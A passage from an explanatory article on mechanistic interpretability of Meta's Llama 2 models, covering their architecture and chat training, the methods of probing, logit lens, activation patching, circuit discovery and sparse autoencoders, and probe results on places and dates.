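# Mechanistic interpretability of the Llama 2 models: what has been found and what the methods can and cannot show

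## What are the Llama 2 models, and why have researchers looked inside them?

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released in July 2023. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Meta published the weights, the billions of numbers that a network learns in training, so anyone who accepts the licence can run the models, record what each part computes, and change those computations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. They try to find which components produce an output and what information those components carry, and they hope to describe the process as a procedure that a person can follow step by step.

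*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (weights), usually written 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B. Meta held back the 34B model for lack of time to red-team it, which means attacking it on purpose to find unsafe behaviour. In March 2026, *Llama 2 Family*, the Hugging Face page where Meta distributes the weights, still did not list a 34B model. Each released size comes as a base model, trained only to predict the next token of text, and a chat model, Llama 2-Chat, which is the base model after further training on dialogues and human preferences.

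The Llama names are easy to confuse. Meta's earlier LLaMA 1 came in 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B sizes, so "the 7B LLaMA" in a 2023 paper may be either of two different networks, the older of which was trained on half as many tokens. A 65B model is always LLaMA 1, but a 70B model can be Llama 2 or Llama 3. Even a careful reader could misidentify the models in *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which uses plain "LLaMA" in its subtitle but reports experiments on Llama 2.

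### The parts of the network

All the Llama 2 models are transformers, the standard design for language models since 2017. Each model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some authors call a "feedforward network".

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Vector width | Attention type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
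| 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | Each head has its own keys and values |
| 13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 5,120 | Each head has its own keys and values |
| 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 8,192 | Grouped-query: 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values |

The layer counts and widths come from Chen and colleagues. The head counts for the 7B and 70B come from *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), and the 13B's from a copy of its configuration file, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json*. A similar file on Hugging Face gives the 70B's eight key-value sets. The 13B's width and the 70B's total number of heads are both 5,120 by coincidence. Dividing width by the number of heads per layer gives 128 in every row, so the 70B's heads are the same width as the 7B's, but it has five times as many in total.

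An example from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) helps show what the parts do. After the text "A report about the Impressionists", a good model should favour "has" over "have", because the verb has to agree with "report" even though the nearest noun is plural.

The tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. (It splits numbers into single digits, which matters for experiments on arithmetic.) Each token then picks out its own row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is its starting vector, 4,096 numbers long in the 7B model. At this stage the vector at the last position holds information about the last token and nothing else. From here on the vector is a running total. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, and researchers call this running vector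 the residual stream. With $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, one layer performs two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}_i, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current vector and a key from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. Then it collects a weighted sum:

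$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 128 in these models, and the $W$ matrices are learned. Ferrando and colleagues split the head into two circuits. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In the example, a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "report" and copy the information that the noun is singular. To account for word order, Llama 2 rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

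Every attention head in the 7B and 13B models has its own keys and values, while each group of eight heads in the 70B model shares one set and differs only in queries and outputs. Sharing saves memory and time, but it may also affect how well circuits found in the smaller models apply to the 70B model.

The MLP layer makes the second addition, working on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers (13,824 in the 13B, 28,672 in the 70B), applies a non-linear function and projects the result back to the original width. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. On a common reading, which Ferrando and colleagues adopt from earlier work, a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the vector, and its output weights are what it adds to the stream when the pattern is present. Llama 2 uses a variant named SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same vector,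 so each neuron depends on two patterns at once and this reading fits a little less well.

After the last layer the output matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into 32,000 scores, one per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these scores (logits) into probabilities. Since every component has only ever added to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x^{0} + \sum_{l,h}\text{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_l \text{MLP}^{l}\Big) W_U$$

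The sum has 1,057 terms in the 7B model (the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers) and 5,201 in the 70B model. A researcher can compute how much each term raises the logit for "has" relative to "have". Much of the field's method starts from this sum. However, Llama 2 rescales the vector by its root mean square before each block and again before the output, so the terms' effects on the logits add up only if the researcher holds that scale fixed. The sum also captures only direct effects. A head in layer 5 may contribute almost nothing directly to the logits and still be indispensable because a head in layer 20 uses its output.

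### How Meta made the chat models

The chat versions have the same architecture as their base models but different weights. Meta changed the weights in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage the model still predicted next tokens, but on prompts paired with good answers, and only the answer tokens counted towards the training loss. Meta began with public instruction data, found that a smaller set of its own examples gave better results, and stopped after collecting 27,540 of them.

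Human preferences supplied the next signal. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different model variants and chose the better one, and Meta gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons. With these and some public preference data it trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model starts as a copy of a chat model; its output layer gives way to one that produces a single score $r$. Training lifts the score of the chosen response $y_c$ to prompt $x$ above that of the rejected response $y_r$ by minimising

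$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the margin $m$ is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. The resulting scores are a rough guide to human judgement. On Meta's own safety test set the safety model picked the annotators' choice in 64.5% of pairs, though it reached 94.3% on pairs where they had marked one response as significantly better.

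Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trained the chat model to earn high scores, through five successive versions. Up to the fourth, Meta relied on rejection sampling: generate several answers to a prompt, keep the one with the highest score, fine-tune on it. Later it added proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that updates the model continually on its own fresh outputs. The quantity to maximise was

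$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

for an answer $g$ to a prompt $p$. The term $\tilde{R}_c$ is the rescaled reward: the safety score where the prompt carried a safety tag or that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The last term penalises the tuned model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from the original $\pi_0$. It restrains the output probabilities, so it leaves open how far the internal computation moved.

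Two details of this process matter for later experiments. First, only the 70B chat model generated answers for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers. If the 7B and 70B chat models share some internal feature, this distillation may be part of the reason. Touvron and colleagues left its effects to future work. Second, after the third RLHF version, Meta applied a technique named Ghost Attention so that an instruction given once at the start, such as to act as Napoleon, would hold over many turns. The technique changed the training data, not the attention mechanism. Anyone who studies a chat model under instructions to play a part is therefore studying a model trained specifically to follow such instructions.

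### Why this family suited the work

Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information in a model's internal vectors. Both need access to activations, the numbers that each part of the model computes while processing an input. Companies that sell only a chat window or text interface don't provide these, but with open weights, researchers can get them using software. The documentation for TransformerLens, a library built for this purpose, describes hooks on every notable activation, which let users inspect or alter individual attention heads and MLP layers (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026).

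Besides having open weights, as other models did, the Llama 2 family offered a fairly clean comparison across sizes. Meta trained all the base models on the same data mix, for the same 2 trillion tokens, with the same batch size and context length. However, the 70B also differs from the 7B and 13B in its grouped-query attention and its learning rate, which was half theirs. An effect that appears only at 70B could in principle come from scale or from either of these differences.

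Chen and colleagues gave the three base models multiple-choice questions and took the option each model rated most probable as its answer. On 3,070 factual questions, the 7B and 13B both scored 57.9% and the 70B scored 58.7%, so they concluded that size adds hardly any factual knowledge. On maths problems where the wrong options contained calculation errors, the scores were 28.7%, 30.2% and 48.3%, in order of size. Yet when Touvron and colleagues had the same models answer open factual questions without options, the average scores rose steadily with size, from 48.9% to 55.4% to 63.6%. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the question sets differ. But they leave it unclear whether the 7B lacks the facts or holds them and fails to produce them, which researchers have a way to find out if they can read the model's activations.

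The matched base and chat versions allow another comparison. Each component in one has a counterpart in the other, such as head 12 of layer 15, so researchers can run both models on the same text and see which components changed. But Meta released only the base and final chat models. A difference between them might come from supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling or Ghost Attention, and researchers can't easily tell which without the intermediate versions. Touvron and colleagues also don't name the datasets in the pretraining mix, so outsiders can't trace what a model learned to the text it came from.

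Hardware limits also shaped the research. At two bytes per parameter, the 7B model's weights take about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card, while the 70B's take about 140. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), an experiment on multi-step questions, used the 7B base model because computing resources were limited.

Some later results come from descendants of Llama 2. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) built Code Llama from the Llama 2 weights at all four sizes, training them on a further 500 billion tokens of mostly code (1 trillion for the 70B), at least a quarter as many as in the original training. They also changed the rotation frequencies that encode position in attention. A finding in Code Llama is therefore weak evidence about Llama 2 itself, and findings in the 34B can't be checked against the original because Meta never released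 it. The Allen Institute for AI also started from Llama 2 base weights to make Tulu 2, a second chat-tuned descendant alongside Llama 2-Chat, but used its own instruction data and, for some versions, its own preference training.

By 2026 Llama 2 is several generations behind the strongest open-weight models. Its immediate successor, Llama 3, kept nearly the same architecture, although even the 8B version uses grouped-query attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and more training. People still download the old weights. In March 2026, Hugging Face's download counters showed about 479,000 for the 7B base model and 339,000 for its chat version, but fewer than 9,000 for each of the two 70B models.

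## How do probing, activation patching and circuit tracing work?

Researchers read Llama 2 7B's activations, using either a small classifier (a probe) or the model's own output layer, to find out whether the model lacks a fact or only fails to produce it. But a network can carry information that it never uses, so they also change activations and check whether the output changes. Circuit tracing applies the same kind of test to the connections between components.

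### Linear probes

A researcher trains a probe on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. Take the residual-stream vector $x$ at one layer and one token position, and a yes-or-no property $y$ of the text. A linear probe estimates

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Since $w \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $w$, a probe that works also supplies a direction in activation space along which the property varies. For a quantity such as a year, the researcher drops $\sigma$ and fits $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$ by least squares, usually with a penalty on large weights.

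Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, trained probes of the yes-or-no kind on Llama 2 7B. They gave the model a question together with a passage that either supported the answer it had memorised or contradicted it. From the activations at the last position before the answer, the probe had to tell which kind of passage the model had read. They trained separate probes for each layer by minimising

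$$-\log P(y) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \lambda = 3 \times 10^{-4}$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, which makes it harder for a probe with 4,096 weights to memorise its training examples. Each question appeared in only the training set or the test set, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising questions it had already seen. Over 20 repetitions with different random seeds, test performance rose from the first layer to the middle layers and then declined, so the disagreement between passage and memory is easiest to detect about halfway through the network. However, separating the questions doesn't rule out that the passages differ in some other way. In one of the two datasets, the contradicting passages were made by swapping names in real ones, and a probe might detect odd wording instead of the disagreement.

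High test accuracy has another possible explanation, which is that the probe worked out the property by itself from simpler ingredients in the vector. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, the control task. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun. For the control, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap selectivity:

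$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on identifying nouns and 90% on random labels would be weak evidence about what the model represents. Scores of 92% and 55% would be much better evidence. This check only works if the test inputs repeat items from training, as words do. If every test question is new, its random label can't be predicted, so the control score stays at chance however powerful the probe is. In that case, a more useful comparison is to train the same probe on the embeddings alone, or on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture.

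### The logit lens

The output layer already turns residual-stream vectors into words, so a researcher can apply it early. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the vector after layer $l$ and skips all the remaining layers:

$$p_i^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(x_i^{l})\, W_U\big)$$

Norm is the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ is its output matrix. Applying the formula after each layer shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there. For "A report about the Impressionists", a researcher might find that "have" scores higher than "has" in the early layers but lower in later ones, which would suggest where the model makes the verb agree with "report". The procedure takes one forward pass (one run of the model on the text) and needs no training data.

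The logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors share the output layer's coordinates, so that the direction that means "has" after the last layer also means "has" after layer 10. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of rewriting it. But training applied $W_U$ only to the final vectors. An early layer could store "the subject is singular" along a direction that later layers convert into a preference for "has", and the lens would then produce meaningless output even though the information is present. The tuned lens, a variant, trains a linear correction for each layer. Its results are more readable in early layers, but it has the same problem as a probe, since the trained correction may compute part of the prediction itself.

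The plain lens has no trained parts, so it can't learn a property by itself, but it can only show things that correspond to tokens. For example, no token represents the idea that a passage contradicts memorised information, and a long name may appear only as its first fragment.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. The researcher copies it from one run of the model into another run on a different prompt, then measures how the output moves. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. It takes three runs:

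1. In the clean run, the model reads the clean prompt and the software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the software overwrites one activation, such as the output of head 12 in layer 15, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the altered value.

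The usual measure is the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Rome)}$. To compare results across prompts, researchers express the change as a fraction of the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Then

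$$E = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

Restoring this one head's output has moved the model halfway from "Rome" back to "Paris". An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. If the patched run had given −3, $E$ would be negative, about −0.17, and the head's clean output would be working against "Paris". Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" partly because probability can miss such components. In the corrupted run, that probability is already close to zero, so it can't fall much further.

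The effects of different components don't have to add up to 1. Two heads that each score 0.5 might together restore the full answer, or only half of it if they carry the same information.

To find the important components, a researcher repeats the third run for every head or layer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) shows such a sweep on GPT-2 Small, which is much smaller than any Llama 2 model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, patching had an effect only at the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moved to the last position, so attention heads in those layers must have carried the information there. The sweep locates the information but doesn't show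 what the model does with it along the way.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that depend on the person, but it misses any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Some earlier experiments added random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject for a similar one, since noise can give the layers inputs they don't normally receive.

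### Sufficient or necessary?

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean answer depends on that activation, and the two tests can give very different results.

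Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole mechanism. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects both words. A researcher who only denoised single components would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

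Redundant components have the opposite effect. If either of two heads can supply the needed information, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. A component can therefore be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. "Sufficient" here means only that the activation is enough to reverse the difference between these two prompts when the rest of the model runs as usual, not that it is enough to do the task alone.

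Ablation is a related test in which the researcher removes a component's contribution and checks what stops working. The result depends on what replaces that contribution.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The whole contribution, including any part that is the same for every input | Later layers may receive vectors unlike any they met in training |
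| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | What varies from input to input | The average may itself be a value that never occurs |
| Resample | The component's value on another input | What differs between the two inputs | The result depends on the choice of the other input |

Suppose a head always adds between 9 and 11 units along some direction, with an average of 10. Zero ablation shifts the stream by about 10 units, mean ablation by at most 1, and resample ablation by at most 2. If later layers rely on the constant 10, zero ablation will make the head look vital to every task, even though it carries almost no information about any particular input. Resample ablation with a chosen corrupted prompt is the same operation as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching with a corrupted prompt over zero or mean ablation because it allows more precise experiments.

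### From components to circuits

A sweep produces a list of important components, but to describe a circuit, a researcher also needs to know which components feed which. Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where ordinary patching can't distinguish between two possibilities. Components A and B both affect the output, and B reads from A. A may affect the output only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B boosts or dampens the signal.

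Path patching separates these possibilities by changing what one component receives from another and leaving everything else alone. The residual stream is a sum, so the input to a later component $r$ contains the output of an earlier component $s$ as a separate term. The researcher runs the clean prompt and swaps that one term:

$$x_r' = x_r - s_{\text{clean}} + s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Only $r$ receives the altered input. If patching the path from A straight to the output changes the answer, A has a direct effect. If the answer changes only when the path from A to B is patched, A affects the answer through B.

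The number of possible paths through a model grows quickly with its size. Llama 2 7B has about 1.6 million connections, or edges, between components, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small. Both figures count one edge from each component to every later one and treat the query, key and value inputs of each head separately.

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches these edges automatically. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted run, and measures how far the output probabilities move from those of the full model. Let $p$ be the full model's output distribution, $p_H$ the output when only the edges still in the candidate circuit $H$ carry clean values, and $p_{H \setminus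 e}$ the output after removing edge $e$ as well. ACDC removes the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{H \setminus e}) - D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_H) < \tau$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. The search is greedy, which means that it never restores an edge, so the order of the tests can affect the result. If two heads are redundant, ACDC may drop the one it meets first because the other still covers for it, and then keep the other.

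Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking a proposed circuit by noising everything outside it, on a broad range of prompts, and seeing whether the behaviour survives. The formula for $E$ also applies here, with the circuit's logit difference in place of the patched run's. The result is one common measure of faithfulness. A score near 1 means that the circuit alone comes close to the full model's output, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one that would do so.

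Attribution patching trades accuracy for speed. Nanda estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change for a tiny change in each number of an activation $a$:

$$LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This first-order estimate treats the rest of the network as linear around the corrupted run. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components. The same passes can also score the edge from $s$ to $r$, by multiplying the change in $s$ by the gradient at the input of $r$.

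| Method | What it tests | Passes for one prompt pair | In Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One component at one position | 2 forward, plus 1 forward per patch | 102,400 patches for every head at each of 100 positions |
| Path patching | One edge | 2 forward, plus about 1 forward per edge | About 1.6 million for all edges |
| ACDC | All edges, in a greedy search | Up to about 1 forward per edge | Up to about 1.6 million |
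| Attribution patching | All components or edges, by estimate | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |

At ten forward passes a second, 1.6 million passes would take nearly two days. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, counting a backward pass as roughly two forward passes. The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 26,000 times for Llama 2 7B.

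In the Eiffel Tower example, the true change was 3, from −2 to 1. A gradient estimate of 2.4 would give a normalised effect of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which is close enough to mark the head for closer study. Nanda found that the estimate works decently for small changes, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as a whole residual-stream vector. He treats it as a way to find candidates to test with real patches. Edge Pruning, a later method, instead uses gradients to train a mask that determines which edges to keep.

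### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect circuit of heads and MLP layers may explain little, because each head or layer does many unrelated things. Even individual neurons tend to respond to mixtures of concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to break activations down into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

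A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for one activation vector. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give, it expands the vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i f_i + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $f_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds when it is active. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while holding most entries of $z$ at zero, either with a penalty or by keeping only the $k$ largest.

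An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. It takes the MLP layer's input and predicts the MLP layer's output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wide approximation of the MLP layer in which few units are active at once. To trace a circuit, a researcher can replace the MLP layer with a transcoder and follow the computation through its features.

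Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this idea at the AI company Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$z^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l} x^{l}), \qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} z^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $l$. Replacing all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with these features produced a network whose top token matched the original's on about 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%, which excluded the easiest cases.

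A match on half the prompts is too low for the replacement to stand in for the model. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention weights and the scale factors of the normalisation at the values from the original run. The altered network then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a combined connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the edge between them is

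$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

With one transcoder per layer, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the weight from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is the product of the direction that $s$ writes, the frozen network between the layers, and the direction that $t$ reads. Each edge is the source feature's activation times this weight, so a source feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6 adds 1.2 to the target's input, and one with activation 5 and weight −0.1 subtracts 0.5. Each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

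The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. The default settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.

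The altered network could reach the same output as the original in a different way, so the graph is a hypothesis that needs testing in the original model. One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size, and these combined to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph had the broad structure right but did not predict every number.

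Because the method freezes attention patterns, an attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. If the key step in a behaviour is determining where to attend, the graph will miss it.

Circuit tracing can target a probe's score instead of a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this, and the resulting graph shows which features make a concept readable in the residual stream. This helps show where the information came from, which a probe's high accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

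### Which learned features exist for Llama 2?

Anyone with the Llama 2 weights can use probes, the logit lens and all forms of patching, but somebody has to train SAEs and transcoders for each model before they can be used.

Zhao and colleagues trained a public set of SAEs for the 7B base model on 10 billion tokens. The SAEs have 131,072 features for each layer they cover, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Training took about 300 hours per layer on an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics card, so all 32 layers would take about 9,600 hours. The weights are on Hugging Face in yuzhaouoe's *Llama2-7b-SAE* repository, whose first commit was on 28 September 2024. The weights file for layer 15 is 4.3 gigabytes.

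Zhao and colleagues used these SAEs to edit layers 12 to 15, pushing the model towards either the passage or its memorised answer. When they replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction from the edited features, accuracy fell almost to zero because the reconstruction lost information that the model needed. They had to keep the original vector and add only the change they wanted.

Searches up to October 2026 found no public transcoders for any Llama 2 model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders with 4,096 features each on the 7B chat model, but the weights do not appear to be public. The searches also found no public SAEs for the chat models, the 13B or the 70B, although a small upload is easy to miss.

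Newer Llama models have better SAE coverage. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers one large model and one small one. These SAEs can't replace ones trained on Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors happen to have the same number of dimensions as Llama 2 7B's, so the software might run without an error, but the two models were trained separately and have different directions. SAEs trained on the Llama 2 7B base model are more likely to work on the chat version, which Meta made from the base model, but a researcher would still have to measure the reconstruction error there first.

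Attribution graphs may still be possible for Llama 2 despite the lack of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same steps work with a model's ordinary MLP neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested both approaches on 30 prompts, scoring how much of the influence in each graph ran through features instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope, a publicly released family of transcoders, scored higher than neurons, but another type that keeps only the $k$ largest activations did not. A researcher could therefore start with the 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 2 7B without training anything, though neurons are often harder to label.

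## What facts about the world and about truth can be read from Llama 2's activations?

Probing gave some of the earliest results on Llama 2's internals, in October 2023, three months after the release. Some researchers trained probes to read where places are and when events happened, and others whether a statement is true. Many of these probes are accurate on examples left out of their training data. It is less clear what they detect and whether the models use it.

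### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. They ran each name through the 7B, 13B and 70B base models and saved the residual-stream vector at the name's last token after every layer. With one row per name, the vectors form a matrix $A$ and the true values a matrix $Y$. The probe is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights:

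$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

For places, $Y$ has one column for latitude and one for longitude, so the probe learns a direction for each. The table gives the fit on test names at 60% of each model's depth. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

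| Names | Number | Target | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
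| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The probes fit better on larger models for every dataset. The scores on the world dataset overstate how precisely the probes locate places, because a probe that could only distinguish continents would still score fairly well. The New York dataset is a harder test because many of its entries are obscure schools and housing blocks. Even the 70B model's activations explain only about a third of the variation there.

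In all three models, the probe's fit rises steadily through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The early layers must be assembling the information, because the last token alone often doesn't identify what is being named. In "Stephen King's It", the last token is "It", and attention heads have to bring in the author's name before the vector can contain information about the novel. Gurnee and Tegmark also put all of an author's or artist's works in either the training data or the test data, so the probe couldn't score well by learning when a particular person was active.

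Using a small neural network with 256 hidden units as the probe hardly improved on the linear probe and was often worse. Prompting the model for the information, for example with "What is the latitude and longitude of", also made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit considerably worse. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got a better fit by adding a full stop and reading the vector there, so the models seem to collect information about a sentence at its closing punctuation. The work on truth found the same thing.

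### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and nothing that corresponds to latitude. A probe could still predict latitude by giving each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude:

$$\widehat{\text{latitude}}(x) = \sum_c \text{latitude}_c \cdot [x \text{ is in } c]$$

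Every place would be mapped to the centre of its country and $R^2$ would be high, but the geographic information would come entirely from the labels the researchers supplied.

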